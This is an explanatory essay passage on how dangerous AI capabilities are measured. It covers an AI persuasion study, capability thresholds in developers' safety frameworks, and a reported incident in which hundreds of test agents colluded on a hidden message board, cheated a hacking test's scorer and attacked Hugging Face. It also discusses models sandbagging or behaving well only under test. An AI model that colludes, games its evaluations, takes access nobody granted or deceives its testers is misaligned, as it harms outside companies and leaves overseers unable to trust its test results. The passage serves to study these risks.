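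Better defenses would not keep out a system that can persuade an employee to let it in. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for their ability to forecast such events, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human skill depends more on tools and training than on biology. They think teams of trained forecasters with simple tools can already do about as well as the available data allow, because events are partly a matter of chance.

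*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by Oxford University, AISI and others, tested persuasion directly. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics themselves.

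In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness matters in chess but is irrelevant in most areas. The false claims in these conversations were also about as persuasive as the true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

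But the study doesn't refute their prediction, because giving away part of a pound costs very little and many people like giving to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. We still don't know whether AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to do something that will ruin them.

The shift in opinion due to AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later. That matters a lot in an election campaign but less in a fraud, where the victim has to agree only once. Getting people to engage is another obstacle. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and typically talked for 14 minutes, whereas a stranger who receives an unexpected message can delete it.

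General indexes usually combine tests that computers can mark, and these tests don't check whether anyone has changed their mind. Measuring the AI's advantage therefore required an experiment with real people. The models were told to persuade, so the experiment, like AISI's simulations, measured capability. It did not measure how often a model would try to manipulate someone without being told to.

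### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard hacking test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another through a secret message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized themselves into a hierarchy. About 700 joined the attack.

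Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' actions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept their cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators concluded the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents attacked a company to do well on a test, which is the kind of instrumental reasoning Omohundro imagined in his chess computer.

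Human hackers break into companies too, so we can explain the breach without assuming that the agents were more intelligent than we are. Their propensity to cheat turned their skill into an attack. Their large number and their ability to communicate also mattered, and a test of a single agent would not reveal either.

A general index would have given no warning of this. A hacking test could have shown that the agents were able to do it, but not that they would. The nearest thing to a warning was GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests the month before. But the cheating lowered the model's time horizon, so someone who looked only at that number would have thought the model less impressive because of the very thing that made it more worrying. (The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have used a different model, so this was a warning about OpenAI's methods more than about these particular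 agents.)

Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the breach supports their advice, since OpenAI should have controlled the agents' access better. But it is also a problem for them, because they expect developers to find bad behavior in trials before it can do much damage, and here the trial caused the damage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, as predicted in the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

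One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The claim that it was a warning is easier to accept than the claim that it might be the last one, which is a forecast about how quickly agents will learn to avoid detection or do irreversible harm.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

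Developers mostly judge danger by asking whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company promises to take extra precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its 2025 version, sets two levels in each of three areas. In outline, they are:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
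| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself |
| AI research | Is worth as much as a strong engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI starts with automated tests. If a model scores above a preset mark, specialists examine it more closely, and the company then uses judgment to decide whether it has reached a given capability level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which reduces access but doesn't remove the capability.

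The definitions affect which tests are relevant. The Critical level for hacking refers to well-defended systems, so completing AISI's simulations, which had no active defenders, would not be enough to show that a model had reached it. The Critical level for AI research can be judged by how quickly new models appear, so the company is less likely to mistake more code for more progress. But it would learn that its models had reached this level only after they had sped up its research.

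Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons of known kinds. It reaches CB-2 if it can help more expert groups make new kinds that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

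These two statements are compatible, because help with a known weapon isn't help with a new one. But the thresholds contain words such as "significant", which raise the same difficulty as "greatly" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A trial like the biology one should settle whether a model has reached CB-1, but it is unclear whether a 1.4-fold increase in a novice's chance of success would count. Hong and colleagues note the lack of consensus on how much help is meaningful. A company could reasonably decide either way, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

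Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. A model somewhat below the threshold for hacking might still get into a bank if it could persuade an employee to reveal a password. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who uses AI to look through social media profiles, pick out employees and write them personal emails. Each task is harmless on its own, and a model asked to write one of the emails lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse should be outside the model, such as email filters and screening orders for biological materials.

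Abilities that nobody tests don't show up in the results. OpenAI's framework originally listed persuasion, but the company removed it in 2025 and said it would handle the risk in other ways. A general index is more useful here than in any of the cases above. If abilities tend to rise together, a sudden jump in the index is a reason to test for dangers that aren't on the list, even though the index can't identify them.

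The hardest systems to judge are those that behave differently during a test. A model might do badly on purpose so that its developer releases it, or behave well until it has more access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. People who fear superintelligence doubt that these methods will work against a system much cleverer than its examiners, and neither side can point to a test of such a system.

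A system that misbehaves only rarely can pass a test by luck, even if it doesn't try to hide. If an agent attacks another company in one run out of 10,000, a developer that tests it 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The same agent would cause about 100 attacks in a million runs. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate what motivated the most serious ones. Records from everyday use cover far more runs than a test can, so they may reveal behavior too rare for testers to find.
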